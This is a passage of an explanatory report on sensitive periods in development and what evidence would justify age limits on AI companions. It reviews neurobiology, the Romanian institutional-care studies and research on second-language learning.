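# Sensitive Periods in Development and Age Limits on AI Companions

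## What is a sensitive period, and how would one be shown?

Socially interactive AI is software that converses and behaves as a social partner, including companion apps, general chatbots that people use for company, and talking toys. An AI companion is a system of this kind whose purpose is friendship, romance or emotional support. Lawmakers, companies and professional bodies restrict minors' use of AI companions, often on the grounds that childhood and adolescence are sensitive periods for social and emotional development, when an experience can have a lasting effect that it would not have on an adult.

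An age limit on AI companions needs a reason why a 15-year-old may not use a product that a 19-year-old may use. That reason has to be an age-differentiated risk, meaning one that is larger at some ages than at others for the same product and the same amount of use. If a product harms everyone equally, that is a reason to fix it or warn everyone, not to set an age limit. A sensitive period would create an age-differentiated risk, but so might other differences between the two users that have nothing to do with lasting change in the brain.

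### Sensitive, critical, expected

Most current definitions of a sensitive period go back to the neurobiologist Eric Knudsen. In *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (2004), he used the term for any limited period of development in which experience affects the brain more strongly than it does earlier or later. A critical period is a sensitive period in which the experience is essential to normal development and missing it has a permanent effect, even if the experience is provided later.

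A barn owl's juvenile months are a sensitive period for learning to locate sounds, but not a critical period. Owls find prey by ear, and a young owl uses what it sees to calibrate its map of where sounds come from. If an experimenter distorts the young bird's hearing or vision, it acquires a badly skewed map. It can still recover a normal map as an adult if its senses are restored and it lives in rich enough surroundings.

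Researchers do not keep to this usage. Dehorter and Del Pino (2020), in *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation*, wrote that the field still lacked a consensus on what separates critical periods from sensitive periods, and proposed reversibility as the test. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, used "critical period" throughout because the phrase is familiar, but conceded that nearly all the phenomena they described were probably sensitive periods. When an argument about children uses the term "critical period", it is worth checking whether the evidence is about permanence or only about heightened influence.

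One explanation for why sensitive periods exist is that some inputs, such as patterned light, speech and a regular caregiver, are so consistent in the life of a species that normal development has come to rely on them. These are called expected experiences, where "expected" means dependable over the species' evolution, not consciously anticipated. Other learning, such as the layout of one's own town, depends on circumstances particular to the individual.

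Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin (2020), in *Sensitive periods in human development*, define a sensitive period as a window in which the brain is ready to encode one particular kind of expected input. They advise against defining it simply as the ages when experience has its most lasting impact, because many kinds of learning change with age and the timing of a true sensitive period can shift. Evolutionary biologists tend to prefer a simple comparison between ages. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, call a life stage sensitive if experience shapes the organism more during that stage than during others, whatever the mechanism. This definition is more useful for an age limit, since a law has to compare ages anyway. The stricter definition is still useful here because applying it means identifying which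 input the brain is ready to encode. Human brains did not evolve with chatbots, so if AI affects a sensitive period, it presumably does so by reducing or changing an expected experience, such as dealings with other people.

### Ducklings, kittens and monkeys

The concept began with research on birds. In the 1930s the ethologist Konrad Lorenz described imprinting, in which a newly hatched duckling or gosling attaches itself to whatever moves nearby, bird or not, and follows it from then on. Ramsay and Hess, in *A Laboratory Approach to the Study of Imprinting*, list three features that Lorenz said distinguish imprinting from other learning: it happens very fast, it is limited to a very short part of life, and it is irreversible or at least hard to extinguish. Knudsen classes imprinting as a critical period because later experience does not change the preference.

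Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found physiological evidence for the idea by stitching one eyelid shut in young animals. The closed lid let light through but blocked shapes. Kittens that spent their first three months this way were blind in the covered eye, although the eye itself was healthy. Their visual cortex had changed, and most cells there now responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

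The monkey experiments that Wiesel (1981) summarised in his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, are still a model of how to demonstrate a sensitive period. One monkey had an eye closed for 18 months from two weeks of age, and nearly all the recorded cortical cells came to respond to the other eye. A six-year-old adult also had an eye closed for 18 months and showed no obvious change. Closures that began at ten weeks and at one year had intermediate effects. Clinical experience with people is consistent with these results. Children born with cataracts often have lasting deficits after surgery, while adults who have had cataracts for years see normally after surgery. Wiesel estimated that the human sensitive period lasts up to five or ten years, with susceptibility greatest in the first year.

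Different stages of the same neural pathway can have sensitive periods that end at different times. When one of the monkey's eyes was closed at one year of age, its cortical cells shifted their preference moderately toward the open eye, but the incoming nerve fibres in the cortex's main input layer looked just as they do in an adult. Knudsen expects a similar sequence in language and social development, with circuits for simple processing settling before the circuits that depend on them. So a claim that adolescence is a sensitive period for social development is incomplete unless it specifies which capacity and which experience.

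On the standard account, which Starkey, Horstick and Ackerman (2023) review in *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*, the critical period in the visual cortex opens when a class of fast-firing inhibitory cells matures. Drugs that strengthen inhibition early can make it open sooner. Several mechanisms then close it. A mesh of molecules called perineuronal nets forms around these cells, and myelin, the insulation on nerve fibres, carries proteins that limit rewiring. An enzyme that dissolves the nets can restore plasticity in adult animals. In *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity*, Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026) identified another mechanism in mice, in which light around the time the eyes open raises a stress hormone that acts on the brain's support cells and so limits plasticity. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) dispute the standard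 account of the opening. They argue in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* that the visual cortex learns continuously from before the eyes open, and that the only defining feature of a critical period is that it closes and leaves its results fixed. Nearly all of this research concerns the senses of laboratory animals, and Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin describe knowledge of human sensitive periods as still limited in many domains.

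### The idea as a formula

A simple sum makes the claim precise:

outcome = baseline + the sum over ages of w(age) × experience(age)

Here experience(age) is how much of something a person gets at a given age, such as months with an eye covered or hours a week with friends. The weight w(age) is how much one unit of that experience at that age changes the later outcome. If w is the same at every age, the outcome depends only on the lifetime total, not on when the experience came. A sensitive period is a hump in w, or a dip if the experience is harmful and the weights are negative. A timing effect is the part of the outcome that depends on the age at which the experience came rather than on its amount.

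Wiesel's results roughly trace such a curve. Before six weeks of age, closing a monkey's eye for a few days substantially changed eye preference. Over the next several months, a marked change took several weeks of closure, and in the second year any change took months. So a day of closure in the first weeks had perhaps ten or more times the effect of a day in the second year.

The formula does not require plasticity to peak in infancy. Walasek and colleagues modelled organisms that develop over 20 time steps. They use imperfect cues to judge their surroundings, such as whether they are safe or dangerous, and develop a body or temperament to match. Natural selection favoured late sensitive periods only when the cues became more reliable as the organism grew. When cues were most reliable early on, plasticity was also highest then. The model shows that a late sensitive period is possible in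 principle, but not that any human trait has one.

The formula also treats w as fixed, whereas experience can shift it. Kittens reared in total darkness stay susceptible to eye closure much later than kittens reared in the light, and young songbirds that hear no song can still memorise one at an age when their peers no longer can. Early experience also constrains what later experience can do, which a plain sum leaves out. The formula is still good enough for stating what a study would have to find.

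### What a study would have to find

Evidence for a sensitive period must show an effect that differs by age, at equal dose, and that lasts.

Research on one age group cannot meet the first condition. If heavy use of some product goes with loneliness in teenagers, that doesn't show whether the same use affects 30-year-olds as much. A study has to test the difference between the age groups directly. Finding a statistically significant effect in teenagers and a non-significant one in adults is not enough, because two estimates can be nearly the same and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

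Dose is harder to separate from age. Suppose teenagers who use a chatbot fare worse than adults who use it, but the teenagers spend four hours a day on it and the adults one. The difference in hours may explain the gap. Wiesel's comparison was clean because he could hold the dose at 18 months and change only the age. Almost no research on children has a comparison like this.

To show that an effect lasts, researchers have to measure it well after the experience ends. Wiesel's group closed one monkey's eye for nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then left both eyes open for four years. The animal slowly regained the use of the eye, but its acuity stayed well below that of the other eye, and most of the recorded cells still did not respond to it. A low mood that lifts a week after someone stops using an app is a harm, but it isn't evidence of a sensitive period.

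The same monkey's behaviour recovered further than its cortex did. Knudsen argues that this is typical because later stages of processing compensate, so behaviour understates what happened to the circuits. For example, a child whose early squint prevented stereoscopic vision may judge depth very well from other cues. A null result in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the circuits were unaffected. But changes in circuits can also be a poor guide to function. Gorzek and Trachtenberg point out that ocular dominance, the balance between the eyes on which the classic measurements rest, does not predict how well a cell registers depth, and that shifts in it do not track the severity of visual deficits. A change in circuitry with no detectable effect on how a person lives would be a weak basis for a law.

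### Timing or amount: a worked example

Human studies usually rely on deprivation that researchers did not cause, because it would be unethical to deprive children deliberately. The most important cases involve psychosocial deprivation, a lack of responsive care and stimulation that can occur even where children have food and shelter, as in Romania's understaffed orphanages. If children enter such an institution at birth and those who leave for families later do worse, the age at which the losses appear does not by itself show a sensitive period, because the children who left later were also deprived for longer.

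Take two accounts of what is going on, with losses in standard deviations (on an IQ test one standard deviation is 15 points).

Model A has a sensitive period. Each month of deprivation between 6 and 24 months of age lowers the outcome by 0.1 standard deviations, and deprivation at any other age has no effect.

Model B has no sensitive period. At any age, the first 6 months of deprivation are harmless, and each further month adds 0.1 to the loss, up to a maximum of 1.8.

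| Ages at which the child is deprived | Loss under Model A | Loss under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| Birth to 12 months | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Birth to 24 months | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Birth to 36 months | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 24 to 36 months | 0 | 0.6 |

The two models make identical predictions for every child who enters at birth, including the sudden onset at 6 months and the plateau after 24, which look like a window opening and closing. Neither a larger sample nor a statistical adjustment can separate the effect of a child's age on leaving from the effect of months of deprivation, because the two numbers are the same when deprivation starts at birth. The predictions differ only when deprivation starts later. A child who spends the third year of life in the institution loses nothing under Model A and 0.6 under Model B, or about nine IQ points.

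The two models also call for different policies. Under Model A, protecting children between 6 and 24 months is most urgent. Under Model B, a long stay in an institution does damage at any age, so policy should limit the length of stay. If the exposure were hours with an AI companion instead of months in an institution, Model A would support an age limit and Model B would support a limit on use for everyone.

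The time children have had to recover is a third variable. If researchers test all the children at age eight, those who left at 12 months have had seven years in a family and those who left at 36 months have had five, so some of the gap may be unfinished recovery. Testing the children repeatedly helps with this. Research on AI companions will have a similar problem. Suppose 17-year-olds who started using a companion app at 12 fare worse than those who started at 15. Their younger starting age could explain the difference, but so could their five years of use, compared with two for the later starters.

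Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin list several reasons why even a clear timing effect from deprivation can mislead. Removing an expected experience can delay the window itself, so the ages found in deprived children may not apply to other children. Children without parents are also under severe stress, which has its own effects. And complete deprivation is so rare that results from it may not carry over to ordinary variation in experience. Complex social abilities present another problem, because nobody knows exactly which inputs are necessary.

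### Three routes from AI to a child

When a child talks to an AI, the "experience" in the formula depends on how the AI might cause harm. It could do so by at least three routes, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

Displacement is the loss of time with people to a machine. It is a mild form of deprivation, so the orphanage studies are most relevant to this route, though the deprivation they examined was far more extreme. The amount of displacement depends on what the machine replaces, since an hour taken from television doesn't reduce time with friends. A child with nobody to talk to may have little time with people to lose.

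Altered input is social practice that differs in kind from practice with people, such as practice with a partner who never disagrees or tires. A child could get a good deal of it without losing any time with friends. The nearest research design is what Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin call substitution, in which the amount of an expected experience stays roughly normal but its character changes. Examples include adoption into a country with another language and an experiment in which wild sparrows learned songs from loudspeakers, but only during two periods of development. Whether the partner responds can also matter. Knudsen describes young songbirds that are too old to learn from a tape recorder but can still learn from a live adult that interacts with them as it sings. Findings in songbirds are weak evidence about children, but this one is a reason not to assume that a system that responds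 will affect development in the same way as a passive screen.

Acute harm is immediate injury, such as encouragement of self-harm or exposure to sexual content. Explaining it requires no theory of lasting developmental change, and the shape of w is irrelevant. If a chatbot talks a 15-year-old into hurting herself, the harm occurs that day whether or not adolescence is a sensitive period for anything, and the same could happen to a 40-year-old. An age limit based on acute harm therefore requires different evidence, namely that younger users encounter such content more often or are more likely to act on it.

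## What do studies of children raised in institutions show about timing?

Most of the strong human evidence on psychosocial deprivation and age comes from two groups of Romanian children. British families adopted the first group after Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, and the English and Romanian Adoptees study followed them into adulthood. The second group lived in Bucharest's institutions a decade later, when the Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned half of them at random to foster care. Both studies found damage that lasted into adulthood, and children who reached a family early did better on many measures in both. It is much harder to tell whether their age mattered apart from the time they had spent in institutions.

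### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

The 165 Romanian children in this study arrived in the UK between February 1990 and September 1992, aged between two weeks and 43 months. Most had spent nearly all their lives in institutions with very poor hygiene, too little food, and little personal care or stimulation, so their deprivation was physical as well as psychosocial. The comparison group was 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered deprivation. Researchers assessed both groups at ages 6, 11 and 15. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports the adult results, from ages 22 to 25.

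In most adoption research, the children who leave an institution first may be the healthier ones, which would make early adoption look beneficial even if it had no effect. *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains why that bias is small here. The children entered very early and almost none left until the regime fell, so their age on leaving depended mainly on their age when it fell. Deaths could have biased the results the other way. By some estimates infections killed 40% of the children each winter, so those who survived a long stay may have been hardier than average, in which case the study understates the harm.

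The researchers divided the Romanian adoptees into 67 who had spent less than six months in institutions and 98 who had spent more. They chose six months because earlier analyses had found a jump in problems among children with six to twelve months of deprivation. Of the 67, 21 had gone to their adoptive families directly from home, so the evidence that a short stay does little lasting harm comes mainly from the other 46.

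Four problems were much more common in the longer-deprived group during childhood:

- disinhibited social engagement, meaning that a child is too friendly or intrusive with strangers and unaware of social boundaries
- autism-like difficulties, especially in communication, which the researchers called quasi-autism
- inattention and overactivity
- cognitive impairment, defined as an IQ below 80.

The first three were still more common in this group in adulthood. Clinicians had thought children grow out of the overfriendliness, and the researchers had at first expected the quasi-autism to fade. Ordinary life was also harder for many of these young adults.

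| | UK adoptees | Romanian adoptees, under 6 months in an institution | Romanian adoptees, over 6 months in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed as young adults | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| No qualifications beyond GCSEs, the exams taken at 16 | 19.0% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| Used mental health services, up to age 11 | 5.8% | 13.8% | 21.6% |
| Used mental health services, ages 11 to 14 | 8.5% | 14.8% | 31.0% |
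| Used mental health services, ages 15 to 23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |

The middle column gives some reason for caution about the six-month line. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found that the briefly deprived group mostly matched the UK adoptees on symptoms, and none of the differences between those two groups in the table is statistically significant. But only 50 briefly deprived people and 39 UK adoptees took part as adults, and a study that small can easily miss a moderate difference. The briefly deprived group also falls between the other two on mental health services and qualifications.

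Cognitive impairment followed a different course. At ages 6 and 11, an IQ below 80 was far more common in the longer-deprived group than among the UK adoptees, but the gap had closed by their early twenties. A later analysis of the same adoptees, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), found that after age 11 IQ rose faster in those deprived for longer, which is consistent with their still catching up a decade or more after adoption.

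Emotional problems such as low mood and worry followed the opposite pattern. The groups were practically identical at age 6, but by young adulthood these problems were three to four times as common in the longer-deprived group as in the others. Living with the earlier difficulties may have caused them, or early deprivation may have left a vulnerability that stayed hidden until adulthood. If the study had stopped at age 11, its results would have wrongly suggested a lasting loss of IQ and little emotional harm.

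Outcomes also varied a great deal among the longer-deprived adoptees. Of the 72 assessed as adults, 15 (21%) had not met the criteria for any of the problems at any age, while another 18 had met the criteria for at least one problem at every assessment.

### Why the adoptees study could not identify a window

As in the worked example above, the step up in problems after six months could mean either that a sensitive period opens at that age or that the first six months of deprivation are harmless at any age. Nearly all the children had entered institutions soon after birth, so the duration and timing of their deprivation overlapped. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues wrote that this overlap prevented them from examining sensitive windows in any detail.

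Members of both research teams took a similar view in an earlier review of the literature on institutions, *VI. Sensitive periods* (Zeanah, Gunnar and colleagues, 2011). They concluded that, in most domains of development, institutional care confined to the first four to six months of life carries no significant extra risk of long-term problems. They found the evidence for sensitive periods after that age less compelling, and thought the reasonable conclusion was simply "the earlier the better". Like Knudsen, they also warned that studies of complex behaviour probably miss sensitive periods in the underlying circuits.

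Other research on institutions suggests that the amount of deprivation matters. Nelson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the length of time in an institution was the best predictor of lower IQ. They also describe children adopted from British residential nurseries before the age of four and a half, whose IQs by age 8 were similar to those of children raised by their biological parents. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed window for IQ that closes in the second year, unless the nurseries gave young children enough of what they needed. The quality of care in an institution does seem to matter, since children adopted from institutions in China have fared better than those adopted from Eastern Europe.

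The adoptees study is better evidence on whether the effects last. By age 11, about 27% of the Romanian adoptees had received psychological therapy and 45% had received special educational support. In 2017 the researchers concluded that the effects seemed to persist despite years of good care in supportive families. But in 2026 Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues found that children who had more therapy and educational support improved more between age 11 and adulthood in autism symptoms, inattention and overactivity, overfriendliness, and IQ, even after adjusting for how long they had been deprived. They found no such link with adult mental health.

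However, the children were not randomly assigned to receive help. Those who received it tended to have more severe symptoms at 11, and extreme scores tend to move toward the average even without help. If the help did contribute to the improvement, these problems are persistent but can still change, which fits a sensitive period better than a critical one.

### The Bucharest experiment

In Bucharest, a team led by Charles Zeanah, Charles Nelson and Nathan Fox randomly chose which institutionalized children would be offered foster care, whereas researchers had no control over which Romanian children British families adopted. The team screened 187 children from all six of the city's institutions for young children and excluded 51 on medical grounds, such as genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol exposure. The remaining 136 were between 6 and 31 months old, with an average age of 22 months. The team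 assigned 68 to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. It also recruited 72 children of similar age and sex who had always lived with their families.

Romania had only recently legalised foster care and had few foster places, so the project built its own network. It paid the foster parents a salary, and its social workers supported them. The investigators assessed the children at 30, 42 and 54 months, then handed the network over to the local authorities. They continued to follow up with the children into their twenties.

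Over the years many children moved, some out of their first foster home and some from the usual-care group into families. The main analyses still compare the children by the group to which they were randomly assigned. This avoids bias, because children who move may differ from those who stay, but it probably understates the effect of family life. By adolescence the analyses are comparing people who were offered a family early with people who joined one later or never did.

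In the early assessments, children in the foster group had higher IQs and more secure attachments to their caregivers than children in the usual-care group. Because the children were randomly assigned, and the two groups started out alike in age, sex, birth weight and the share of their lives spent in institutions, the offer of foster care is the likely cause of these differences.

### The ages at which windows seemed to close

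The investigators looked for sensitive periods by comparing children in the foster group who were placed with families at different ages. Nelson and colleagues reviewed the results in 2019 and reported, for each outcome, the age before which placement had the greatest effect.

| Apparent closing age | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 12 months | Physical growth; repetitive movements such as rocking |
| 15 months | Speaking; understanding speech |
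| 18 months | Heart-rhythm response to stress at age 12 |
| 20 months | Brain response to one's own errors at age 8; teacher-rated social skills at age 8; "competence" at age 12 |
| 24 months | IQ at 54 months; reading; security and organisation of attachment; brain rhythms at age 8; stress-hormone response at age 12 |

The order, from growth and basic movements to IQ and attachment, fits the idea that simpler capacities settle first. But the evidence for these ages is much weaker than the evidence that foster care helps, because the investigators randomised foster care but not the age at placement. That age depended on how old a child was when the project began. Children placed when older had therefore spent longer in an institution and had less time to recover before any later assessment. They may also have differed from the start, since no relative or adoptive parent had taken them out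 earlier.

The small size of the group adds to the uncertainty. Each closing age comes from dividing at most 68 children into earlier and later placements. Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026) followed up 47 of them and reported a median age at placement of 775 days, or a little over 25 months, in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*. Dividing the group at 24 months therefore splits it nearly in half, which gives a comparison of the two subgroups the best chance of detecting a difference. Several of the closing ages in the review are exactly 24 months. The true boundary for those outcomes could be some months earlier or later, or there could be a gradual decline with no boundary.

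For some outcomes, the review reports no age at which a sensitive period ends. Foster care reduced psychiatric symptoms and improved social competence with peers, but age at placement made no detectable difference to either. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and most executive functions (planning and self-control skills) hardly responded to foster care at any age. A few abilities, including recognising faces and emotions, seemed unaffected by institutional life. Nelson and colleagues were not surprised that some outcomes lacked a clear cutoff, since many brain circuits contribute to something as broad as mental illness and no single sensitive period would cover them all.

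If the study found no cut-off age for an ability, there may be no sensitive period, or the sensitive period may end after 33 months, by which age every child in the foster group was with a family. For example, if the window for some social ability stays open until age five or ten, all of these children were placed before it closed, and the study would find no effect of timing.

The review seems inconsistent on social competence, the domain closest to the worry about AI companions. Its text lists peer social competence among the domains with no critical period, but its table gives 20 months as the closing age for teacher-rated social skills at age 8 and for "competence" at age 12. These may be different measures, since a teacher's rating of social skills covers more than dealings with other children, but the review does not explain the difference. It would be unwise to cite the Bucharest project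 as evidence of a sensitive period in peer relations based on that table.

### An early advantage that faded

A timing effect is evidence of a sensitive period only if it lasts, and the best-known timing effect in the Bucharest study faded. At four and a half, children placed in foster care before 24 months had clearly higher IQs than those placed later. At ages 8 and 12, age at placement no longer made a detectable difference, but at 12 the foster group as a whole still had higher IQs than the usual-care group.

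Nelson and colleagues suggest two explanations. Years in a good family may have allowed the later-placed children to develop other neural routes to the same abilities, which would make this a sensitive period rather than a critical one. Or deprivation may have kept the window open longer than usual, so these children kept benefiting at ages when a typical child would have gained less. A simpler explanation is that there was never a window for IQ, and the later-placed children had just had less time to recover by age four and a half. The British adoptees' IQs were also still recovering in adolescence, which fits all three explanations.

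In 2023 Kathryn Humphreys and other investigators on the project combined 7,088 observations from the follow-ups. The benefits of foster care lasted, but the advantage of earlier placement faded by adolescence. This makes it less likely that the fading of the IQ effect was a chance result from one test at one age.

The synthesis also found that children whose foster placements broke down fared worse on some outcomes than those whose placements lasted. The disruption may have harmed them, or children who were already troubled may have been harder for families to keep. According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, the investigators found no strong evidence that boys and girls responded differently. They could not analyse how individual children's functioning changed over time, so the synthesis can't show how the gap between earlier and later placements closed, for example whether the later-placed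 children sped up or the others levelled off.

Some timing effects lasted. Children placed at different ages still differed in brain rhythms at 8 and in stress-hormone response at 12, more than five years after the last child had joined a family. These differences fit a sensitive period better than the IQ differences do, though here too the children differed in length of stay as well as age at placement. Their practical importance is also less obvious than that of IQ or mental health.

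### Follow-ups in adolescence and adulthood

In recent papers from Bucharest, researchers ask whether the quality of care a child received at 3 or at 12 mattered more for an outcome at 16. They can compare the two because these children's caregivers changed so often that the quality of care could differ widely between those ages.

For the brain, the answer depended on which feature was measured. Lurie, Gruhn and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality and Adolescent Cortical Structure*, examined the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at age 16. The quality of the earliest caregiving was consistently related to thickness in several regions, while the quality of later caregiving was not. Surface area was related to the quality of care throughout childhood and adolescence, in different regions. The thickness result is the best recent evidence from the project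 that the first years matter more. It is still a correlation, because the project randomized who was offered foster care but not how warm or attentive a caregiver was in any given year. Differences in thickness also do not establish that people live differently.

A second paper, *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (Hare, Psouni and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite pattern in a psychological measure. Sixteen-year-olds made up stories from lists of prompt words, for instance about a child who has to discuss a bad maths test with a parent. Raters scored the stories from 1 to 7 on how far they showed someone in distress turning to another person and getting help. Teenagers who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15, the foster group 3.79 and the usual-care group 3.60. The foster and usual-care scores did not differ significantly, although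 foster care had made attachments more secure when the same children were three and a half.

The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted these scores better than the quality of care before age 5. Hare and colleagues suggest that children update their expectations of other people as they gain experience. However, the difference in predictive strength was only just statistically significant, and the measurement method also changed. At 30 and 42 months, coders rated an hour and a half of video. From 54 months on, staff who knew the families gave an overall rating based on many hours of contact. The later ratings may have predicted the scores better because they drew on more contact with the families.

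Other findings also suggest that care in the teenage years still matters to this group. In *Heightened sensitivity to the caregiving environment during adolescence* (2020), Colich and colleagues reported that better caregiving in adolescence was associated with stronger responses to reward and fewer psychological symptoms. They suggested that adolescence might be a second chance for children who were deprived early, an idea also based on research into stress hormones at puberty.

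The clearest recent result about social life comes from comparing the two randomly assigned groups. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an assessment of practical skills for independent living when participants were nearly 19 on average. The usual-care group functioned at the level of a typical 12.5-year-old, and the foster group at that of a typical 15.2-year-old. Foster care helped most with communication and social skills, but both groups were well behind people who had never lived in an institution. A difference of nearly three years, so long after the assignment, is strong evidence that what happens to very young children can have lasting social consequences. It doesn't show how much of the gap opened in the first three years and how much opened later, while the foster group was still receiving better care. The quality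 of care at ages 12 and 16 accounted statistically for part of the difference.

Findings on physical health are a reason not to treat "the earlier the better" as a universal rule. Mens and colleagues found that, at age 22, the foster group had a higher body mass index and a larger waist than the usual-care group. Deprived children often gain weight quickly once their care improves, and this catch-up growth can raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes. Age at placement was related to only one of about a dozen measures, a marker of average blood sugar, which was higher in those placed later. With that many tests, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

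### Ages with no evidence

The evidence that severe deprivation harms very young children is about as strong as human research can provide. The Bucharest trial showed that moving a child from an institution to a family before the age of three causes improvements that can last into adulthood. The adoptees study showed that more than six months in the worst institutions can leave social and attentional problems that persist through two decades in good homes. Governments have good reason to move infants out of such institutions quickly, whether the timing or the amount of deprivation does more of the damage.

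The case for a window is weaker, and it covers only a short stretch of life. The oldest child in the adoptees study left Romania at 43 months. Neither study included children who lived in ordinary families until the age of 5 or 12 and then entered an institution, a comparison that would separate the effect of age from that of the amount of deprivation. Experiments with rhesus monkeys, described by Nelson and colleagues, come closer. Researchers removed the mother from the social group when her infant was one week, one month or three months old, and the infants who lost their mothers earliest behaved most abnormally. The infants differed by less than three months in how long they went without a mother, while many of the abnormalities lasted for years, so age at loss is the likelier explanation, though this experiment covers only infancy.

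The findings about care at 8, 12 and 16 do not fill the gap, because they come mostly from young people who had already been through severe early deprivation and may respond to later care differently from others. None of the research includes anyone whose deprivation began in adulthood, so it cannot show whether a 15-year-old is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old to losing the company of other people. *Do natural experiments have an important future* also raises the question of whether findings from extreme deprivation apply to milder and more common kinds. A teenager who sees friends somewhat less often is far less deprived than a child in a Romanian orphanage was.

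## What does second-language learning show about age limits on learning?

Research on language learning covers the ages after early childhood that the studies of institutions leave out. Language is the best-measured human case of a sensitive period because millions of people begin a second language at different ages, as migrants or at school, and a grammar test can measure how well they have learned it.

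Hartshorne (2022) reviewed the literature in *When Do Children Lose the Language Instinct?* and concluded that children clearly learn languages more successfully than adults, but that researchers don't agree on why this is so, when the advantage fades or how fast it does.

Linguists usually call children's advantage in learning a second language a critical period. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), use the phrase for any shortfall among adult learners, whatever its cause. By Knudsen's definitions, that is at most a sensitive period, and it may not be one if the cause is a lack of time or motivation.

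### Starting age, years of practice and age at the test

A learner's test score can depend on the age at which exposure began, the years of exposure since then, and the learner's age at testing. For anyone who has kept learning, age at testing equals starting age plus years of exposure, so researchers can't vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. For example, if they compare people who began at 5 with people who began at 15, each after ten years of exposure, they are comparing 15-year-olds with 25-year-olds.

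Short experiments don't solve this problem, because children's advantage appears only over years. In the first months of learning, adults do better than children, perhaps because they use conscious strategies and draw on their first language.

Most researchers have therefore tested people who have been learning long enough that they have presumably stopped improving, and plotted their final level against the age they started. Hartshorne and colleagues show why that curve cannot be used to determine when the ability to learn declines. Suppose it takes ten years to master a language and the ability to learn collapses at 15. A child who starts at 5 has the full ten years, but one who starts at 7 has only eight, and one who starts at 10 has five. Final levels therefore begin to fall for starting ages above 5, even though a 14-year-old in this example learns as well as a 5-year-old.

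Researchers can also mistake different patterns of decline in learning ability for the same one. In simulations, an ability that declined steadily from infancy and one that dropped suddenly in late adolescence produced indistinguishable final-attainment curves.

### From 69 people to the census

In a small 1989 study that shaped the modern debate, Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport asked 46 Korean and Chinese immigrants to the United States, along with a group of native speakers, to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Age of arrival strongly predicted the scores of immigrants who had arrived before about 16 (a correlation of −0.87), but it predicted almost nothing for later arrivals (−0.16). People who had arrived at 8 to 10 scored below native speakers, while those who had arrived earlier did not. The results seemed to show a sensitive period that begins to close at about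 7 and ends by the mid-teens.

Later studies found a much weaker contrast between early and late arrivals, or none. To test whether chance could explain the disagreement, Hartshorne and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 69 people, the size of the 1989 study, from their own much larger dataset. The correlations in these simulated studies varied so widely that all the earlier published correlations fell within their range. The estimated age at which learners first fell behind native speakers could be almost any age. Hartshorne and colleagues estimated that a reliable curve would require more than 10,000 people.

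In 2003, Kenji Hakuta, Ellen Bialystok and Edward Wiley used US census records, which covered enough people, to plot immigrants' English against their age at immigration. They found a steady decline with no break at any supposed closing age. But people rated their own English on a four-point scale, which is too coarse to distinguish a fluent speaker who makes occasional errors from a native speaker, the difference at issue. Even if final attainment were measured perfectly and declined smoothly, learning ability could still fall suddenly at some age.

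A brain study that the linguist Monika Schmid described in PsyPost's *At what age is it easiest to learn a second language?* (2016) has the same limitation. Her team recorded the brain activity of 29 native speakers and 66 learners of German as they heard sentences in which the article did not match the noun's gender. Native speakers showed a strong response typical of noticing a grammatical error, but learners often did not, particularly those who had started late. The change with age was gradual. But the youngest learners had arrived in Germany at 7, so Schmid acknowledged that the study would have missed a window that closed before then.

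### Two-thirds of a million test-takers

Hartshorne and colleagues recruited their sample with an online grammar quiz that predicted people's native language and dialect of English. Facebook users shared it more than 300,000 times, and 669,498 people gave usable answers. The analysis used 95 questions that speakers of all the main English dialects answer alike. It compared people who grew up speaking only English, "immersion" learners who were bilingual from birth or had learned mainly in an English-speaking country, and "non-immersion" learners who had spent a year or less in an English-speaking country.

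The researchers then modelled how grammar builds up over time. In simplified form:

proficiency = 1 − exp(−the sum, over ages from first exposure to the test, of input × r(age))

Here r(age) is the learning rate, and input is how much English a person receives in a year. The sum has the same form as the earlier formula for sensitive periods, with r(age) replacing w(age). The exponential makes gains shrink as the learner approaches full mastery, which has the value 1. In the model, r stays constant up to some age and then falls along an S-shaped curve. A computer tries many combinations of turning point and steepness and keeps the one that best reproduces the scores.

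The model can find the age at which learning ability drops because that drop depends on age, while diminishing returns depend on years of practice. If people who started at 3, 8 and 13 all begin to learn more slowly at about 17, they have had 14, 9 and 4 years of practice, so practice alone can't explain the slowdown.

In an invented example, input × r is 0.1 a year up to age 17.4 and 0.05 a year afterwards. After ten years of English, someone who started at 5 has a sum of 1.0 and a proficiency of 0.63, while someone who started at 18 has a sum of 0.5 and a proficiency of 0.39.

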